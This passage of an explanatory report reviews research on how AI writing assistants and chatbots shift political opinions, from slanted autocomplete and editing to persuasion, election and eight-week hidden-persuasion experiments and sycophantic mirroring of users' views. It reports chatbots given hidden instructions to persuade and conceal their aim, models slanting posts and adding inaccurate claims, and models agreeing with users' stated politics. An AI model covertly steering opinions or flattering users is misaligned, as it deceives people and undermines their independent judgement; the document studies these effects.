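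People who saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness, had about four times the odds of covering it in their essay, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in words they had typed themselves. One interviewee said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. So Tom could write a post about stranded passengers even after rejecting every suggestion that mentioned them.

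Bhat and colleagues describe their work as not strictly causal. An autocomplete model continues what is already on the page, so a writer who has started on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Some of the association between suggestions and writing must therefore come from the writer's influence on the model. The random assignment provides better evidence of the assistant's influence on the writer. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people without an assistant, and their prior interests can't explain the difference. However, this comparison includes the text they accepted from the assistant.

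Two interviewees who disagreed with their assistant wrote counterarguments to its suggestions instead. Under self-perception theory, this should push a writer away from the model's position. If many people had written counterarguments, the average shift would have been smaller. No experiment has yet separated self-perception from dissonance or biased scanning, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments were not designed to do so.

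### Why warnings did not help

Most people did not notice that the suggestions were one-sided. About three-quarters of the participants with AI help called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that 30% of people noticed the imbalance when the suggestions opposed their own view, but only 10% did when the suggestions supported it.

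Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before writing and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group shifted any less. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people the AI was going to be biased, or had been, and "nothing helped". This wording was more specific than the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

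The comparison with misinformation may have been misleading. Readers who are warned about false news can reject the false claim, but the argument that the death penalty is cruel isn't a factual error to correct. Someone who learns that the assistant was biased still has to work out what they would have thought without it. By then they may also have defended the argument in their own words, and a warning about the assistant gives them little reason to doubt their own writing.

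A sense of control probably makes this worse. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt free because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas they saw. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside the slanted suggestion. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI. These experiments tested neither idea, but Naaman's would at least avoid the interruptions the interviewees described.

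### What models change when they edit a post

The autocomplete experiments show what an assistant can do when somebody slants it on purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who traced Grok's slant on abortion to a single guideline, also tested whether models slant people's writing by default. They had nine models from five families either improve existing Twitter posts or turn one-sentence arguments into posts. People had written the original texts, which covered 13 contested topics, including gun control, feminism and school uniforms. The researchers told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered a similar tool for its users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026.

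The researchers scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used five classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Each one measured whether a text was more similar to the average human-written text for the topic or to the average text against it. The final score was a weighted average in which the more accurate classifiers counted for more. On human-written Twitter posts, the combined score picked the correct side 87% of the time. The bias of an edit is then

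bias = score after editing − score before editing

One author joked that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly, and added a feminist hashtag. Her post scored 0.70. A Llama model turned it into a proud statement about equality, which scored 0.97. The bias, calculated from the unrounded scores, was about +0.26.

A score near 1 means the classifiers are confident that a text is in favour, not that its author feels strongly. Clearer writing could therefore raise the scores of supportive posts and lower those of opposing ones. But the researchers used balanced samples of both kinds, so these effects should roughly cancel out. Instead, apart from a few combinations of model and topic, every model pushed texts in one direction on every topic. When the researchers added conservative instructions to one model, its tilt in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed,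 which suggests that the scores do track opinion.

Some edits reversed the author's position. The researchers left these out of their main analysis because few people would publish a post that contradicted them, but the reversals clearly show the direction of the bias. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the nine models. The models improved posts on the first five topics and turned arguments into posts on the last three.

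| Topic | Texts against that came out in favour | Texts in favour that came out against |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 17–61% | 0.3–4% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 15–57% | 0.6–6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2–16% | 0.5–4% |
| Donald Trump | 4–12% | 3–10% |
| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% |
| Gun control | 15–37% | 0.2–3% |
| Nuclear energy | 9–29% | 0.2–2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3–2% | 11–23% |

Some of these reversals are probably classifier errors, and in others the model seems to have misread the post. One post sarcastically called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and added #climatechangehoax. The model took the alarm literally and ended its version with #ClimateAction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only closed model in the test, had one of the lowest reversal rates on most topics, but it still reversed 19% of the posts against feminism.

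Most of the edits leaned liberal, but politics doesn't explain all of them. Some made posts more supportive of nuclear energy, which isn't usually a liberal cause, and one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to both Clinton and Trump. A general tendency towards upbeat, supportive text might explain part of the pattern, since a post that praises something usually sounds more cheerful than one that attacks it.

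### Stated opinions and the exception of atheism

To see whether the edits followed the models' own opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for a statement on each topic, beginning "Regarding atheism, I believe that" or the equivalent, and scored it in the same way. The correlation of 0.41 between stated opinion and editing bias is based on only 30 pairs (five models and six topics), so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Squaring 0.41 gives 0.17, which means stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in editing bias. A model that states a favourable opinion of feminism will probably edit posts to favour it too, but the stated opinion doesn't reliably predict how strongly.

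A preference for upbeat text could also explain why the models tended to make posts less favourable to atheism even though they spoke well of it, but the researchers did not test this. Several of the pro-atheism posts printed in the paper mock religion, while posts against atheism quote the Bible or give thanks. Making either kind of post warmer moves it towards faith. For example, a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" became a tribute to how his story still inspires people.

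### What ordinary writing help does to readers

No people took part in the editing study, so it can't show whether readers would notice the changes or respond to them. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model of a social network to estimate how such edits might spread. The autocomplete experiments did measure changes in people's opinions, but every assistant they used was instructed to take a side.

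In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek's model or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full draft. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

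About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made writers seem more confident by 7.8 points out of 100 and more extreme by about 4.5 points. Writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry, which fits the cheerful edits in the other study. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the model had a full draft to work from.

In a later experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked nearly 8,000 readers for their opinions before and after reading such paragraphs. The AI-assisted versions moved readers 1.4 points further towards the writer's side than the human versions did. This difference was 2.9 points where the model had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot, and was not significant where it had changed them little.

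Ordinary writing help can therefore make a text more persuasive. But this experiment measured how strongly a paragraph argued its side, while the editing study measured which side the changes favoured. If an assistant makes posts for and against the strike equally persuasive, average opinion in the city may not move. Nobody has yet shown readers the one-sided default edits and measured whether average opinion shifts in the same direction.

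Most of the writers disliked the idea of appearing more extreme. Yet when the researchers showed a new group a pop-up notice that AI tends to have this effect, they edited no more often and liked the AI versions just as much. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own position reduced it to 3.4 points. But those versions also made writers seem less confident and less clear than the usual AI text did, and writers preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. People might therefore like an assistant less if a company made it more faithful in this way.

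## How conversations with chatbots change political opinions

Unlike a summary or a suggested sentence, a chatbot can reply when people argue with it. Suppose Maria thinks the city should ban strikes by bus drivers and spends ten minutes discussing it with a chatbot. If she says that nurses couldn't get to work during a strike, the chatbot can answer that point, and if she doubts a figure, it can offer another.

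How much a chatbot changes someone's opinion about, say, a drivers' strike depends partly on its instructions. If it has none about strikes, the person gets its default output. A company might also instruct it to favour the drivers without telling users, or a union might run a chatbot built to change people's minds. Researchers have tested all three kinds of chatbot. The largest shifts in opinion come from those built to persuade, which are also the least like the ones people normally use.

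### Default conversations and deliberative polls

The size of a shift doesn't show whether the influence was good or bad. Few people would mind if Maria changed her view because she learned about the eleven-hour shifts, but many would if the chatbot had misled her. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, a standard that doesn't require anyone to decide which opinion is right. In these polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. Their second set of answers suggests what the public would think if it had time to consider the issues properly.

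The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. Each of the 4,088 American participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. About three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while the rest talked to a model about travel. The only instruction to the models discussing policy was not to reveal their name or maker. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

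Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction. They also include some movement that the chatbot didn't cause, because people often answer a little differently when they see the same question twice.

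Hewitt and colleagues compared the chats with the polls by calculating how much average support for each proposal rose or fell. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This pattern was statistically significant both for the political proposals and for those about chatbots. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so answering the questions twice can't explain it. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was.

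The match shows that the same proposals tended to gain support, but not that people weighed the arguments in the same way. If a deliberative poll moved people to the left on energy, for instance, a left-leaning model could match it without giving anyone a balanced account. The researchers accept that a different process can produce a similar result, and they advise against training models to score well on the test.

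The researchers also list weaknesses in using deliberative polls as the standard. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing material, so a poll is never completely free of bias. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. And if a chatbot gave people better information than the poll did, it would still score worse for differing from the poll. About half of the proposals concern chatbots, and many people probably had no firm opinions about them, so the match on taxes, energy and voting is more informative.

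### The party gap stayed the same

In the deliberative polls, the average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale. The chats did not reproduce this important effect. After them, the distance was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change.

The standard deviation of individual opinions rose by about 0.1 points after the chats but fell by 0.13 in the polls. This measure can rise while the party gap stays the same, for example if undecided people within each party split between opposite answers. The rise after the chats was not significantly larger than in the travel group, so part of it may come from answering twice.

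Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain the difference, because a chatbot may be more willing than a political opponent to agree with its user, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation may be that nobody in a private chat has anything at stake. In a deliberative poll, a participant might sit next to a bus driver, hear about his job, and have to explain to him why he shouldn't be allowed to strike.

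### Chatbots with a hidden lean

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of politically biased chatbots. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, and used a neutral version for comparison. Each of 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, talked to one version during two tasks without being told it might be biased.

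In the first task, people gave opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One was a topic conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and the other was one liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law on the wildlife trade. Most people treated the chatbot like a search engine, and 81% of first questions just asked what the topic was.

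Among Democrats asked about a conservative topic, those who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction, compared with those who used the neutral chatbot (the reported logistic regression coefficient was 0.98, and e^0.98 is about 2.7). On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds by about four in both parties. The liberal chatbot reduced support for the conservative topics in both parties.

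But the liberal chatbot raised support for the liberal topics no more than the neutral one did, because the neutral one also moved people in both parties in that direction. Fisher and colleagues had not expected this. The result suggests that a chatbot that hasn't been told to take sides can move people one way on a subject they know little about, much as GPT-4o's default summaries of historical protests seem to have done.

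In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four public services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. The table shows how the average share for each service changed, in percentage points, when participants talked to the chatbot from the opposing side.

| Participants | Chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
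|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans | Liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8% of the budget towards the other party's usual priorities. Some figures in the table do not differ significantly from the results with the neutral chatbot. The differences were clearest in education and veterans' services for Democrats, and in public safety and education for Republicans.

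Participants therefore tended to move toward the chatbot's political lean whatever their own party. Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that people moved even further when the chatbot shared their politics, but in the budget task the largest changes were among people whose politics opposed the chatbot's; people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move.

Knowing about AI may have slightly reduced the chatbots' influence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their views less on the conservative topics, but the evidence of a similar effect among Republicans and in the budget task was weak. About 54% of participants with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who did not. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because the researchers could not randomly assign people to know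 about AI or to notice bias.

The biased chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and to authority, but the conservative chatbot talked more about safety and security, and the liberal one more about fairness. This resembles the slant in news summaries, except that nearly half of the participants in the budget task asked the chatbot for its opinion. The study measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, and it used a model that is now several generations old.

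### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study of directed persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They instructed 19 models to argue for particular positions, and had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of the models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they averaged seven.

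Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more than the message did. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is probably the better guide, since their study was much larger.

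They also varied the models and their instructions to see what made a difference. The table shows how much each variation changed the persuasive effect, in points on the 0–100 scale. Without these changes, most of the effects were between 7 and 11 points.

| What changed | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of the older one (August 2024) | +3.5 |
| Extra training that favoured persuasive replies, in openly downloadable models | +2.3 |
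| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness presumably comes from OpenAI's later training. That difference is more than twice the gain the researchers would expect from ten times the computing power. According to Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint, extra training also raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o, a much larger model. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need the most expensive model.

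Information about the user mattered least. Telling the models about participants' opinions, age or party never made them more than a point more persuasive, although many people fear that a chatbot could find the one argument that works on a particular person. The small effect suggests that an argument that persuades one person tends to persuade others too.

### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive chatbots made many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion, and that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested. Strategies such as storytelling or appealing to the user's moral values worked less well than presenting facts and evidence. But the researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims on its own. An instruction to use evidence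 may also change how confident or well organised a chatbot sounds, which could account for some of the effect.

A separate model checked 466,769 claims, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was instructed to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. The training that made the Llama models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate.

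The errors don't seem to be the reason chatbots persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, a larger share of its claims were inaccurate, but it was no more persuasive. Probably, a chatbot that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of good ones, and people who can't tell the good claims from the bad respond to the number of claims.

When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated shift reached 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. A shift of 26 points would move someone from firm opposition to near the middle of the scale. About 30% of the claims in conversations with these settings were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

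### Three election campaigns

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot instructed to stay polite and factual argued for one of the two leading candidates over three rounds of messages.

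On a 0–100 scale of preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the chatbot supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Reports differ on how far the chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.5 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland it was 2.3. The figures may differ because hers is for conversations about policy, which persuaded people more than conversations about the candidates' personalities. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved supporters of the opposing candidate by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025).

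A similar experiment on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts produced shifts of 10 points or more. Most voters had been hearing about Donald Trump for years and had probably thought much less about psychedelic drugs.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares the answers of people who talked to opposing chatbots. For example, the first row shows the percentage of people who said they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, minus the percentage who said so after talking to the pro-Trump one.

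| Country | Candidate | Difference in intended votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate what either would do alone. The chatbot arguing for Carney, for instance, raised his share of intended votes by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it. The Canadian and Polish figures also come from chatbots that could use facts and evidence. When the chatbot arguing for Poilievre could not use them, it gained him only 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 when it could. This is stronger evidence that facts matter than a count of claims, because the researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot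 could use facts and evidence.

Chatbots also affected how likely people said they were to vote. In the United States, Harris's and Trump's supporters were each about 2 points more likely to say they would vote after talking to a chatbot that argued for their own candidate than after talking to one that argued for the opponent. There was no such effect overall in Canada, and in Poland it appeared only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

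In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate statements than those supporting left-leaning ones. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature, suggests that this reflects imbalances in the information the models contain. It also compares the results with political advertising, which typically shifts votes by less than one percentage point. But a stated intention right after a conversation is easier to change than a vote. A Nature referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked whether 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would matter in a national campaign full of competing messages, and noted that the researchers had not measured what people did. Another pointed out that a move from 100 to 98 would not change anybody's vote.

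### How much is left after a month

Part of the effect of directed persuasion lasts at least a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after more than a month in the American election experiment. At these rates, a 9-point shift would shrink to between 3 and 4 points, and a 3-point shift to about 1.

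This is much more durable than the change in value priorities after a chat about a job offer, probably because the researchers here asked again about the same issue or candidate. The follow-ups don't show how long the remaining third lasts, or whether it would persist after a conversation with someone who argued the opposite.

### Knowing that a chatbot wants to persuade

Fisher and colleagues did not tell participants that their chatbots were biased, whereas participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This difference matters when applying the results to real chatbots, because people may be more guarded when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

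*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to give people information about a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to the same chatbot, which said it represented a campaign for a policy and argued for that policy. Each conversation was about one of 60 issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found relatively large effects. One group got no further information, and another saw a label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

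| What participants saw | Average shift (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, most likely because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to AI. Revealing the instructions halved the shift in opinion. The study had no group without a persuasive chat, so the shifts may include some change that would have happened anyway. This doesn't affect the comparison between notices.

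The EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system since August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that this rule will do little to limit persuasion. They propose that the law also require companies to disclose what a chatbot is meant to achieve. Such a rule would depend on companies telling the truth, and people might start ignoring the notices once they see them every day.

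The result seems to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings had no effect, but in those experiments people had put the arguments into their own words. This notice was also unusually specific, and few campaigns would willingly show voters an instruction to hide the campaign's aim. The halved shift is consistent with an experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), in which ChatGPT was used to correct misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased.

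### Why laboratory shifts overstate everyday influence

Participants in these experiments have to discuss politics to complete the survey, and are usually paid for it. Outside an experiment, someone affected by a bus strike might ask a chatbot when the buses will run again and never mention the right to strike. Someone who did get into a political argument with a chatbot could leave after the first reply they disliked. People who choose to bring up politics are probably also more interested in it than the average participant and have firmer opinions.

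Participants in these experiments also heard from only one side, whereas voters in a campaign might talk to one chatbot and then to a rival arguing the opposite. If two equally persuasive chatbots each reached the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out, or the side whose chatbot voters used last might gain a lasting advantage. The existing results can't settle which would happen.

Laboratory studies could also underestimate chatbots' influence. People use the same chatbot for months and may come to trust it, while an experiment usually gives them one conversation with an unfamiliar program. Only a longer study under more normal conditions can show which of these differences matters more.

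### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took a side

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice input and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

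For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, for instance when a user asked about saving money. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in the laboratory experiments.

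The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion amounts to a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation to a shift of 21.

The hidden persuasion often failed to reach people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Overall, basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations.

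To estimate the effect on those the message did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side:

effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure can't fully explain the difference. The chatbot usually mentioned basic income in passing, in a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their opinions didn't change more.

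The comparison somewhat understates the relative effect of hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. If 40% of that effect remained after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, or four times the hidden effect instead of ten. The hidden effect also seems to have been larger soon after the messages. It was 0.099 among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, though this group was not randomly chosen.

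Even with this restrained approach, participants who used the biased chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not trust it less or use it less during the study. A company that made its chatbot push harder might lose more users but also change more opinions.

In the study, a hidden slant had a much larger effect when it shaped the answer to the user's main question than when the chatbot slipped it into a conversation about something else. In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half of them used a version instructed to present social media more positively, and the others used a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

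The influence of such answers depends on how often people bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration. A company that wanted to change opinions on abortion by hiding a few sentences in answers would have very few chances to do so.

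## How chatbots adapt to the user's own views

A chatbot can also slant its answers by adapting to the person who asks, without anyone at the company planning it. Suppose Nadia thinks that bus strikes usually get drivers a better deal, and Paul thinks that they usually don't. If both ask the same chatbot about strikes, they may get different answers for any of three reasons. They may word the question differently, with Nadia asking what drivers have gained from strikes and Paul asking what they have lost. They may state their views, and the model may agree with each of them. Or the system may remember or infer their views from earlier conversations or from passing remarks in the current one.

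A model that follows its users in this way can push the two neighbours further apart, even if its answers are balanced on average.

### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Much of chatbots' tendency to agree with users probably comes from the stage of training in which people judge a model's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the process. Developers use these judgements to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a new answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, the chatbot learns to agree.

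A weak preference among raters can have a strong effect on a chatbot's answers. Suppose raters who see two equally accurate answers pick the more agreeable one 55% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement slightly higher. A chatbot that only maximised this score would then choose the more agreeable of two such answers every time.

Training on human approval may not be the only reason chatbots agree with users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may also treat a stated belief as a request for supporting evidence, or prefer examples that fit what the user has already said. An early study also suggests other causes. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets and found that the chatbots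 agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. All five tended to agree, including Blenderbot and Godel, two small models from before training on human rankings became standard.

It is hard to train away a chatbot's tendency to agree with users because users are sometimes right. A rater who rewards an answer for agreeing with a user who is right has made no mistake. Zanoni Dias, a computer scientist at Brazil's University of Campinas, says in La Banca's *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (2026) that it is difficult to tell pleasing the user apart from giving a correct answer.

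### How the wording of a question steers the answer

A model that knows nothing about its users can still give them different answers depending on how they word a question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They put these questions to ten models, on ten topics from American, British and Australian politics, and scored each answer on a five-point scale.

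Answers to the two versions differed by an average of 0.74 points, shifting toward the side whose vocabulary was used. Changing the words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs among seven openly downloadable models and 4.2% among three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did so in fewer than 1%. Developers can therefore make a model much less sensitive to loaded words, though the study doesn't show how.

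Questions that contained an assumption had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. For example, one version of an immigration question mentioned pressure on public services, and the other mentioned economic growth. Some of this difference is harmless, because a person who asks about pressure on hospitals wants to read about hospitals, and a judge may score an answer about them as a shift in the model's opinion.

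People tend to ask one-sided questions. Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people often search for something like "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects", and that they don't recognise the bias or correct for it when they read the results. A search engine returns a page of links, some of which may present the other side, but an AI summary condenses the results into a few sentences. Someone who asks only what bus strikes have won for drivers may therefore read a fluent, accurate list of victories that leaves out the defeats.

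### What happens when users state their views

The most extensive test of whether models agree with users' stated views comes from Brazil. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) had 21 models rate 56 pairs of opposing political statements. They told each model that the user was left-wing, that the user was right-wing, or nothing about the user. From 47,376 ratings, they calculated a score between −4 (entirely left-wing) and +4 (entirely right-wing).

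Without information about the user, 20 of the 21 models were left of the midpoint, some only slightly. When the user declared a political side, all 21 moved towards it, and most ended up right of the midpoint when that side was the right. These moves were often larger than the differences between the models' starting positions, so a Brazilian user's stated politics may affect a chatbot's answers more than which chatbot they choose. The models moved most on the economy and public security, and least on corruption, justice and democratic institutions.

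Most models shifted their ratings further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones. Soares and colleagues warn that the statements themselves may explain this, since the right-wing statement in each pair might have been harder to endorse from a neutral position. The ratings, which run from −2 to +2, also don't show what a user would read. La Banca writes that the models omit facts that conflict with the user's views, which is plausible, but the ratings can't confirm it.

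Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the same pattern when they attached short biographies to their questions. Answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points out of five, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made very little difference, so the models responded mainly to a stated political view and hardly inferred one from the user's background.

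Timoneda's experiment is closer to an ordinary conversation. In 7,500 conversations, scripted users chatted with six systems for seven turns, revealing their views as they went, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda scored answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and counted as a refusal any answer that set out both sides without endorsing either.

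The six systems differed widely. GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers about abortion, and its average score ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 900 times. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused about three-quarters of the time. When it answered, it gave strongly conservative users answers that scored almost 0 and gave everyone else liberal answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 also refused most of the time. When it took a position, it gave strongly conservative users firmly anti-abortion answers and strongly liberal users answers near the middle.

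Most of this adaptation would not show up in a chatbot's average position. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with the older Grok 3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, even though its average position had barely changed.

All six systems agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of them kept the same position with every user on climate change and Nazism. They can evidently mirror users or not, and what they do on abortion depends on how their developers trained and instructed them. A refusal that gives the reader a fair account of both sides is still useful, and Anthropic and OpenAI both aim for answers of this kind.

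### What a system remembers or infers

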